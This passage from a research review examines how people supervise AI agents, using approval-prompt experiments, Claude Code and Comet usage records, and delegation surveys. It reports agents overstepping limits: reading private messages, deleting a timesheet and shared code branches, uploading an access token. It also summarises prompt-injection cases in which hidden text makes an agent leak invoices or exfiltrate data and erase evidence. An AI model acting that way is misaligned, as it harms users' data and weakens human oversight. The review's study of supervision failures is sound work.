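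The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who was still being tested. People who approve quickly probably get through more prompts than people who read each one, so the testers who saw the command late may have included more people who approve quickly. This would not matter if Anthropic had chosen at random when each tester saw the command, but it doesn't say how it chose the timing. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for making its automated checker the default.

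Even so, about 83% of testers approved the command when it came early, so getting used to the prompts during the session can't be the main reason for the misses. Some may have brought the habit of approving from other software. Others may not have read the prompt, or may not have understood what the command would do.

### Habituation and rare mistakes

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has approved forty harmless prompts may approve the next one before taking in what it says. Security researchers studied this long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work and reports that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People also tended to accept consent requests by rule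 of thumb when the requests looked like boilerplate. But habituation isn't inevitable, because how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds fatigue and deadline pressure to habit as reasons people approve without looking. It warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

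Sometimes users couldn't catch the mistake even if they read the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can't see the problem from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

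Hossain and colleagues tested approval prompts with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about email and calendars, documents, or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt. When the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%, but the typical decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. Few people would spend that long on each prompt if they received a hundred a day.

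Unsafe requests are also far rarer in ordinary use than the one in two in the experiment, which makes them harder to catch. With the ordinary prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8.3% of the legitimate ones, so 54 of their 64 refusals were right. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would refuse about 83 harmless requests in every 1,000 and have a 45% chance of refusing the unsafe one. Fewer than 1 in 180 refusals would be right. Users whose suspicions are so rarely right will probably stop refusing requests, and then they'll miss the unsafe one too.

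Not reading a request can make sense under the expected-value rule for checking. If reading takes five seconds and catches 80% of errors, and one request in 1,000 is unsafe, reading them all is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than about 1 hour 45 minutes of the user's time. A deleted mailbox would meet that threshold, unlike a misfiled newsletter, but users have to look at the prompt to know which kind of mistake is possible.

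People outside the software industry also let many mistakes through when mistakes were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. One group of 34 had to approve or block every action. Each person in that group decided on 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

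Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Eighty-eight per cent of the group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might appreciate. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the extra actions. But 35% let the agent read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems that Yan tested, so feeling in control didn't mean they had stopped the agent from overstepping.

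The catch rates in these experiments are lowest where mistakes were rarest:

| Experiment | How often the agent made the mistake | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 actions | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, GPT-5 | 1 in 2 answers | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 1 in 2 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 1 in 3 tasks | 39% |
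| Anthropic | 1 prompt per session | 14% |

The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove that rarity is the cause. For example, only Anthropic's testers had a main job other than supervising or checking an agent. But the dangerous command in their test was meant to be obvious, which should have made it easier to catch than a subtle defect in code.

Expecting a mistake seems to help users catch it. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half, then saw their results and fixed 51% in the second half. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants did not check more often in the second half, but they aimed their checks better and better understood what those checks showed.

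This alertness may fade quickly. Some of the agent's other code visibly failed the automatic checks. When the task right after such a failure had a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a user who has just caught an agent emailing the wrong person may read the next draft carefully, then relax once a draft turns out fine.

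### Who catches an agent's mistakes

People who are skilled at a task seem to catch more of an agent's mistakes. In the programming experiment, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. For email, the equivalent of programming skill may be knowing the people and the history behind a message. A human assistant who has worked with a client for years could spot a wrong name or a broken promise that a stranger would miss, even if the stranger knew a lot about AI.

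Experience with automatic assistants may even be a slight disadvantage. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more of this experience were somewhat worse at judging whether the agent's result was correct (r = −.20), as were people with a higher propensity to trust (r = −.17). People with a higher propensity to trust also trusted the agent much more (r = .70 on one scale), but this trait was not significantly correlated with how many tasks people got right. It accounted for only about 3% of the differences in how well people judged the agent's results, so a questionnaire measuring it would be a poor way to identify users who need extra protection.

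Technical knowledge did not protect people from an agent that an attacker had taken over. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with hijacked agents in nine scenarios. In one, a malicious email made the agent send out private data and then delete the evidence. Although 75% of participants felt confident they could spot the risks of AI, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. IT and other technical experts were often easier to fool. Li and colleagues think the experts paid attention to how the agent worked and trusted what it produced.

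This doesn't necessarily contradict the programming experiment, where participants could find a defect by examining the code, which programmers are good at. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the attack came through something the agent had read, remembered or done, and participants had no particular reason to look for it. Expertise probably helps people catch a mistake when they know how to judge the work and have decided to check it.

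Li and colleagues found that a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism and relying on one's own judgement, was more useful. People who already had this mindset noticed attacks at a rate 39.5% higher than others, and trusted the agents slightly less. But so few people noticed anything that most of those with the mindset probably missed the attack too.

The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from interviews, not from experiments that varied how much time people had. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they checked less when they were rushed or when little was at stake. One said of very busy times, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In the experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is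 consistent with hurrying leading to misses, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

People had a better sense of how carefully they had checked than of whether the work was right. Sixteen participants each fixed one of two hidden defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher out of 5 on the task where they fixed the defect. Confidence barely differed between fixed and missed defects. Asking users "Are you sure?" would therefore do little to show whether an email agent's message was right. The agent might do better to ask which parts of the message they had checked.

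## Usage records: how supervision changes with experience

Companies that run agents record what users approve, refuse and interrupt, and these records can show how supervision changes over months of use. The most detailed published records cover Claude Code. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that, compared with new users, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often.

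Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic thinks this gradual rise suggests that trust builds steadily. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have disliked that setting from the start and taken a while to change it. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

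The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The length of these turns didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company suspects that heavy users' growing trust was part of the cause, along with more ambitious tasks and a better product. These turns then got somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may explain some of the fall. If so, changes in who was using the product could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

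Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements and sometimes wrongly classified actions as having human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex.

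Agents take many actions, so irreversible ones can be frequent even at a share of 0.8%. If an agent took 40 actions per task and 0.8% of them were irreversible, it would do something irreversible about once every three tasks. The averages also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible actions, where their involvement matters most.

### Approvals, refusals and bypassed prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published more figures on how people use Claude Code's controls:

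| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Many of the rules users wrote were very broad. Some allowed all shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

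The 62% and the 25% are easy to misread. The 62% includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again", even if they did it only once for a harmless command or later became more careful. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Suppose one user runs 30 sessions with prompts bypassed, and nine others run 10 sessions each with prompts on. Then 25% of sessions start with prompts bypassed, but only 10% of users bypass them.

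The approval rate seems to have risen, since Anthropic had earlier put it at 93%, and refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. People may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have started making fewer unreasonable requests. Users who bypass the prompts don't obviously explain the rise. They probably used to approve everything, so the overall rate should have fallen when they stopped seeing prompts.

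### Watching closely or clicking by habit

Anthropic drew different conclusions from its two sets of figures. In February it took the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent. In August, when explaining why an automated check would replace most prompts, it took the 97% figure as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. Both could be true, because someone may click through prompts and still watch the results, but neither figure is strong evidence by itself.

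A user who has switched on auto-approve gets no approval prompts, so they can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting it. Suppose a new user gets three prompts per turn, refuses 3% of them, and never interrupts. This user refuses at least one prompt in about 9% of turns. An experienced user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns steps in just as often, so the higher interruption rate wouldn't mean closer attention.

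The switch to auto-approve could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupt far more often with auto-approve than without it. Suppose that people on auto-approve always interrupt at one rate and everyone else at another, and that experience only moves people from the second group to the first. If auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of turns, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve and 1% without it. If they interrupted only twice as often with auto-approve, the rate would rise from 5% to just 5.8%.

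So the move to full auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Automatic approval may explain more than this calculation suggests, though, because experienced users who keep the prompts also add rules that let some commands run without one, which gives them fewer prompts to refuse. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user gave the agent missing technical context or a correction, which looks like supervision. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone, 7% because the user wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% because the user had changed their mind about what they wanted.

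The high approval rate is just as ambiguous, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were acceptable. The rate looks worrying mainly because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users don't click through everything. But a plan gives them more to object to. If a plan contained 16 separate decisions and users had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans even if they were no more attentive than with ordinary prompts. Users also seem to care more about the decisions in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan is largely about what to do, whereas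 a prompt to approve a command is mostly about how to do it.

### An independent set of records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After the agent had finished, they pushed back far more often, in about 46% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

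These developers were clearly looking at the results. They objected afterwards about ten times as often as they interrupted, so counting only approvals and interruptions would miss most of their supervision.

Checking results doesn't catch every problem, however. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the code that the developer kept. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the developer and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 where the developer wrote all of it. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of project involved, but it is also consistent with developers noticing that a button doesn't work but not that the code behind it is unsafe.

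The interruption rate stayed stable over the eight months of logs, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% to over 50%. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic compared people by how many sessions they had completed, while Baumann and colleagues looked at all developers month by month, and new ones kept joining. A developer can also have an agent write all the code while approving each step.

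In the logs, users also appear to pay attention to plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was presenting a finished plan, although this step made up only 0.1% of its actions. Based on a rough estimate from the published totals, developers stopped the agent at between a third and a half of its plans, which is in line with Anthropic's 39%. Many of these interruptions may therefore be ordinary plan rejections rather than cases where someone saw the agent going wrong as it worked.

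The two sources differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In the public logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than developers interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only questions that the agent asked through a dedicated question feature, which may explain part of the gap.

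The sample is limited to early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which a developer gave up and kept nothing often never entered the records, so the worst failures are probably missing.

Accident reports are even harder to interpret. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 (28%) involved a user who had auto-approved the agent's actions. That is only slightly above the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed, though the comparison is loose because the two figures cover different agents and users. A count of accidents can't establish that auto-approve is riskier unless researchers also know how much work people did with and without it.

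### Who is still there after 750 sessions

Part of the rise in auto-approve in Anthropic's February study may come from cautious users dropping out, since the end of the curve includes only people who kept using the agent.

The users with the most sessions must have been unusual. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, including weekends and holidays.

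The curve could rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 80 are cautious and use auto-approve in 10% of their sessions, while 20 are eager and use it in 60%. The average is 20%. If 10 of the cautious users and 15 of the eager ones reach 750 sessions and keep their original rates, the average among these 25 is 40%. The average has doubled, as it did in Anthropic's data.

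To tell whether users change with experience or whether those who auto-approve more are just more likely to stay, Anthropic could take only the people who reached 750 sessions and plot their auto-approve rate from their first session onwards. In the imaginary example, the rate would stay flat at 40%. If people do auto-approve more as they gain experience, it would start lower and rise. The interruption rate should be checked the same way, since users who like to steer the agent may also be the ones who stay.

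Dropouts could also hide real change. Some users might switch on auto-approve, lose work because of it, and leave. The remaining users would then look more cautious than the whole group had been. The size and direction of the error are therefore unknown.

In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Abandoning a session isn't the same as leaving the product, but novices are probably less common among long-term users than among new ones. A novice's message also typically led to fewer agent actions, about five compared with about 12 for an expert's. If novices leave, the average number of actions per message rises even if nobody learns anything.

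In that study, experts' messages set off about 140% more actions than novices' did. When Anthropic compared users in the same month with similar occupations, tasks and models, each step up its five-point scale of expertise added 9%, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect differences in these factors rather than in expertise. Anthropic hasn't published a similar adjustment for its comparison of auto-approve use by number of sessions, so that gap might shrink too.

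Even following a fixed cohort wouldn't fully isolate the effect of experience, because the agent and the work change while people gain it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. Someone in their 500th session may be doing a different kind of work with a better model than in their first. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing people who joined in October with people who joined in January, both at their 100th session. If the January group uses auto-approve more, the cause is something other than personal experience with the agent, such as a better model or a different kind of newcomer.

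Anthropic's own staff are the closest thing to a stable group in the published figures. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among customers, by contrast, interruptions rose with experience. The two findings could both be right, because the customer figure counts interruptions per turn rather than interventions per session. Still, the staff figure suggests that people don't always step in more often as they gain experience.

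### Browser and office agents

The largest published study of an agent for everyday tasks covers Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent can send emails, fill in forms and shop. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analysed hundreds of millions of requests by millions of users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Perplexity opened Comet to paying customers first, and the study reports each group's share of users, of people who tried the agent at least once, and of requests to it:

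| Access from | Days of access | Share of all users | Share of agent users | Share of agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 105 | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August | 70 | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October | 20 | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Users in the July group were about twice as likely to try the agent as those in the October group, and on average made nine times as many requests. The July group also had about five times as long to make them, so the difference per day of access was only about 1.7 times. Among people who tried the agent, the July group made about four times as many requests in total, but slightly fewer per day of access. These figures are rough because people could start at any time after they got access, but they give little reason to think that the early users who took up the agent relied on it more heavily day to day than later ones.

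The records also hint at how use develops. Total requests grew slightly faster than the number of agent users. People's requests overall were less often about travel and entertainment than their first requests were, and more often about office work, learning and careers. Yang and colleagues warn against reading much into trends over such a short period, and part of that period coincided with the start of the university year.

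Access to the agent and the kind of work people do seem to matter a lot for adoption. Use per person was much higher in richer countries (r = .86 between the logarithms of agent requests and income per person). People in marketing and sales made about 1.5 times their proportional share of requests, and people in healthcare made about two thirds of theirs. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent settings published on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that adoption in an occupation depended more on whether current AI tools could do its tasks than on its pay or education level. People in occupations that use agents less may therefore trust them just as much.

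According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, Comet didn't ask for approval once the user had started it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for permission before sensitive steps. A Comet user's main decision is whether to make the request, so Comet's records can't show how people move from approving actions to auto-approving them.

A later study suggests that supervision changes with the product even when the task stays the same. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Perplexity's search tool and to Computer, its more autonomous agent. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search tool. Follow-up messages to Computer were more often about checking or extending the work. Three of the study's four authors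 work for Perplexity (PPC Land, *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*), which matters more for the claims about quality and savings than for the time measurements.

OpenAI's records for its agent Codex show that people can quickly start to hand over larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long an experienced person would need for each task users requested. In December 2025, 2.1% of active users with personal accounts requested at least one task estimated at more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The number of weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January, so the two groups were largely different people and the same cohort problem applies.

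Use also grew quickly inside OpenAI, where the population changed less. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and roughly a month later about 75%. The company was running training sessions and encouraging everyone to use Codex, so this is evidence of how fast people can change their habits with a lot of support, rather than how fast they come to trust an agent on their own.

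Each of the top 1% of users at OpenAI had agents running for a combined 71 hours or more per day, an average of about three agents at every hour, including while the user slept. These users can't be approving each step, so they must rely largely on limits set in advance and on checking afterwards. Outside the company, nearly two thirds of personal users never ran two agents at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

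### How much this says about email

Programmers can let an agent run because they can usually test and undo its work. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, lets them review an agent's edits and discard them. Anthropic warns that the move from approving to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in programming, some mistakes are hard to undo. Anthropic's examples from its own staff include an agent that deleted shared branches of code and one that uploaded an employee's access token to an internal computing cluster.

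Inbox labels are as easy to correct as most code edits, so people may switch to auto-approving labels about as readily as programmers do with edits. But a user who auto-approves sending no longer approves each email before it goes out, and has no practical chance to interrupt the agent instead.

In Comet's records, about 5.7% of requests to the agent were about managing email. Of these, 49% involved searching or filtering messages, 33% writing or editing them, 31% deleting messages or unsubscribing, and 9.6% sending them. One request can involve several of these tasks. People asked the agent to write or edit emails more than three times as often as they asked it to send them, which is consistent with wanting to send messages themselves. But some may only have wanted help with the wording, and the records don't show who looked at the messages before they were sent.

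Users were more willing to have the agent contact people on social media and professional networking sites than by email. Sending messages came up in 21% of requests about social media, and sending messages or connection requests came up in 31% of those about professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. Together, these two kinds of request made up about 2.5% of all requests to the agent, compared with 0.55% for sending email. A connection request is short and nearly always worded the same way, so the agent has less to get wrong.

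*How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that few published records break down agents' actions by how directly they affect the world. To show whether users give up control over labelling emails sooner than over sending them, an email provider would need to publish separate approval rates for each and follow the same users from their first week.

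## Surveys of what people say they would delegate

Usage records leave out everyone who has never tried an agent. Surveys can reach those people, but they collect opinions and predictions, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In recent surveys, the share of people who accept the idea of an agent buying things for them ranges from 7% to 70%.

### Forty-five everyday tasks

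From April to July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one random scenario per area, which gave 2,601 judgments. For each scenario, people imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the system to do, on a scale from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (all of it).

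| Area | Example of a task | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Book flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Draft messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Make flashcards from study materials | 2.26 |
| Household | Find a recipe | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancel unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Prepare an expense claim | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keep track of medication | 1.95 |
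| Creative work | Edit a video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Reflect on mood and stress | 1.51 |

Only 15.0% of answers favored handing over the entire task, and 16.0% favored handing over none of it. Support for handing over the entire task was highest for communication (25.3%), while support for handing over none of it was highest for mental health (31.8%). People were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17.0% of answers in favor of handing over the entire task and 18.7% in favor of handing over none of it.

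The high score for communication is weak evidence that people would let an agent send email. Only one of the five communication scenarios mentioned email, and it was about drafting messages. Someone who would let AI write every draft might still object if it sent one without asking, as the students in the OpenClaw experiment did. The other four scenarios covered translation, summaries of conversations, appointments and customer service. Another scenario, drafting messages about performance reviews or pay, was grouped under work, where people wanted less automation. Each scenario got about 58 answers, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare individual tasks reliably.

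People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. They asked for help or advice in about 66% of their comments, for the AI to do the work itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. For scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the AI to do the work. One participant wanted it to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the user keeps the final say. But the comments are much better evidence that people want help than that they want the final say, since only 8.8% explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control. The question didn't mention approval, though, so some people may have taken it for granted.

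### What goes with a wish to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression model to estimate how each factor related to people's answers with the other factors held constant. Most factors had a five-point scale, so the largest possible difference on any of these is four steps.

| Factor | Change in answer per step | Change across the whole scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in an AI agent to complete the task | +0.473 | +1.89 |
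| Wish for the AI to lead when working with a person | +0.200 | +0.80 |
| Has used AI for this task (yes or no) | +0.164 | +0.16 |
| Expected savings | +0.074 | +0.30 |
| Fear that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.31 |
| General attitude to AI (not significant) | +0.028 | +0.11 |
| Privacy concern (not significant) | +0.003 | +0.01 |

If two people differ only in that one trusts the agent "a lot" with a task and the other "a little", the model predicts that their answers will differ by 0.95, slightly more than the gap between travel and mental health. A second model, which treated the answers as ordered categories, gave the same overall pattern.

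The result for trust is less informative than its size suggests. People said how much they trusted an agent to complete the task and how much of the task they would want it to do. They gave both answers within minutes of each other, and it would be surprising if the answers were unrelated. The survey can't show that someone who comes to trust an agent more will then delegate more.

Privacy concern had no independent association with people's answers (p = .862), and the margin of error allows only a small direct effect. People were most concerned about privacy in personal finance and mental health, which tied, yet they wanted almost as much automation in personal finance as in the household. Privacy could still matter through trust. The model holds trust constant, so if worries about data make people trust an agent less, that effect is counted under trust. The same may be true of people's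 general attitude to AI.

Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for age and gender but don't report an effect for either. Neither political views nor income made a significant difference, though people with higher incomes leaned slightly towards more automation (p = .062).

The participants were also unusually keen on AI. About 62% viewed it positively, and 54% used a chatbot or similar tool at least once a day. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The averages from Wheeler and colleagues are therefore probably too high for the general public. Their ranking of the nine areas may apply better to the public, since each person judged a task from every area.

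### How much involvement workers want

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted tasks from their own jobs automated. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks. For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, even after workers had thought about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint.

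Workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −.28). This fits Wheeler and colleagues' finding about fear of a less fulfilling life. Someone who likes writing to customers might not delegate that task to an email agent, even one that does it very well.

The Stanford team also used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent does the task alone, at H3 the person and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Editors were the only occupation in which most tasks were rated H5.

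The team then had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks, with at least two experts per task. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, so workers chose less involvement than the experts on the remaining quarter.

Shao and colleagues read this as workers wanting more agency, but the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who picked H4 may want control, or may doubt that the agent can do the task well. Better agents should narrow the gap between workers' and experts' ratings if doubt is the main reason, but would widen it if workers want control for its own sake, because only the experts would lower their ratings. The experts were judging the agents of early 2025, which could do far less than those of late 2026, so repeating the survey would help distinguish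 the two explanations.

Workers considered human involvement most necessary in tasks with a lot of interpersonal communication. This is compatible with the high score for communication among everyday tasks, because translating a document or summarizing a call involves much less personal contact than emailing an unhappy client.

### Polls of the general public

In October 2026, Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, surveyed 1,442 Australian adults about personal AI agents (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). It found that 26% would consider using one, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. Without such a check, a quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 17% would let it manage a calendar, and 7% would let it make a purchase.

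If half of Australians would allow none of the tasks, the other half would allow at least one, which is nearly twice the share who would consider using an agent. At least 24% of Australians would therefore let an agent do something unsupervised even though they didn't say they would consider using one. They seem to find it easier to agree to a specific chore than to a new product.

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud prevention company SEON. Although 68% said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, 50% were uncomfortable with one using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested. Only 34% would give an agent access to their calendar, and 15% would share financial information.

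YouGov asked the poll question closest to describing an email agent in a June 2026 survey of 1,126 US citizens. Of those surveyed, 28% would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages, and reply for them, without human oversight. This is higher than Conjointly's 17% for managing a calendar, even though a wrong reply usually does more harm than a misplaced appointment. But the polls covered different countries, and YouGov's figure includes people who answered "probably".

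### Age, gender, country and experience

Older people are less willing to delegate, but willingness doesn't fall steadily with age. In Conjointly's poll, 38% of people under 30 would consider an agent, as would 34% of those aged 30 to 55, but only 12% of those over 55. SEON found that Millennials, who are roughly 30 to 45, were less uneasy about card payments than younger adults:

| Generation | Uncomfortable with an agent using their card | Use generative AI |
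|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (adults under 30) | 47% | 44% |
| Millennials | 34% | 47% |
| Gen X | 52% | 42% |
| Boomers | 65% | 32% |

The last column comes from a separate survey of 7,675 US adults by Channel V Media, a public relations firm, described in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026). In generations that use AI more, a smaller share of people are uneasy about card payments, so part of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of experience. Experience can't explain all of it, because Millennials and Gen X differ by only 5 percentage points in use but by 18 in discomfort.

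More women than men were uncomfortable with an agent using their card (56% compared with 43%). In the Australian poll, 28% of men and 24% of women would consider using an agent, a gap small enough to be chance in a sample of that size.

Conjointly also asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, which makes this comparison between countries more reliable than one that combines different firms' surveys. In the United States, 32% would consider an agent, compared with 26% in Australia, and 40% would not trust an agent with any of the ten tasks, compared with 50% in Australia. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, but age made much more difference to the answers than nationality.

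The largest differences are between people with more and less experience of AI. According to YouGov, 52% of people who use AI tools daily would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, from PYMNTS, a publisher that covers payments and commerce, Webster (2026) reports that experience with AI and pressure predict which consumers are ready first, and that people hand over control gradually. *Why AI's Most Experienced Users Ask Agents Different Questions*, also from PYMNTS, adds that people who spend more time with AI keep using it for more kinds of tasks.

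Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, but willing people are also more likely to start using AI. Wheeler and colleagues got closer to separating these effects by asking about experience with each particular task. People who had used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, while how often they used AI in general made no significant difference. This suggests that using a chatbot for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes, may do little to make someone willing to delegate their email. But people may also try AI first on the tasks they never wanted to do, and everyone in the sample had some experience of AI, so the survey provides no evidence about people with none.

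### Why one poll finds 7% and another 70%

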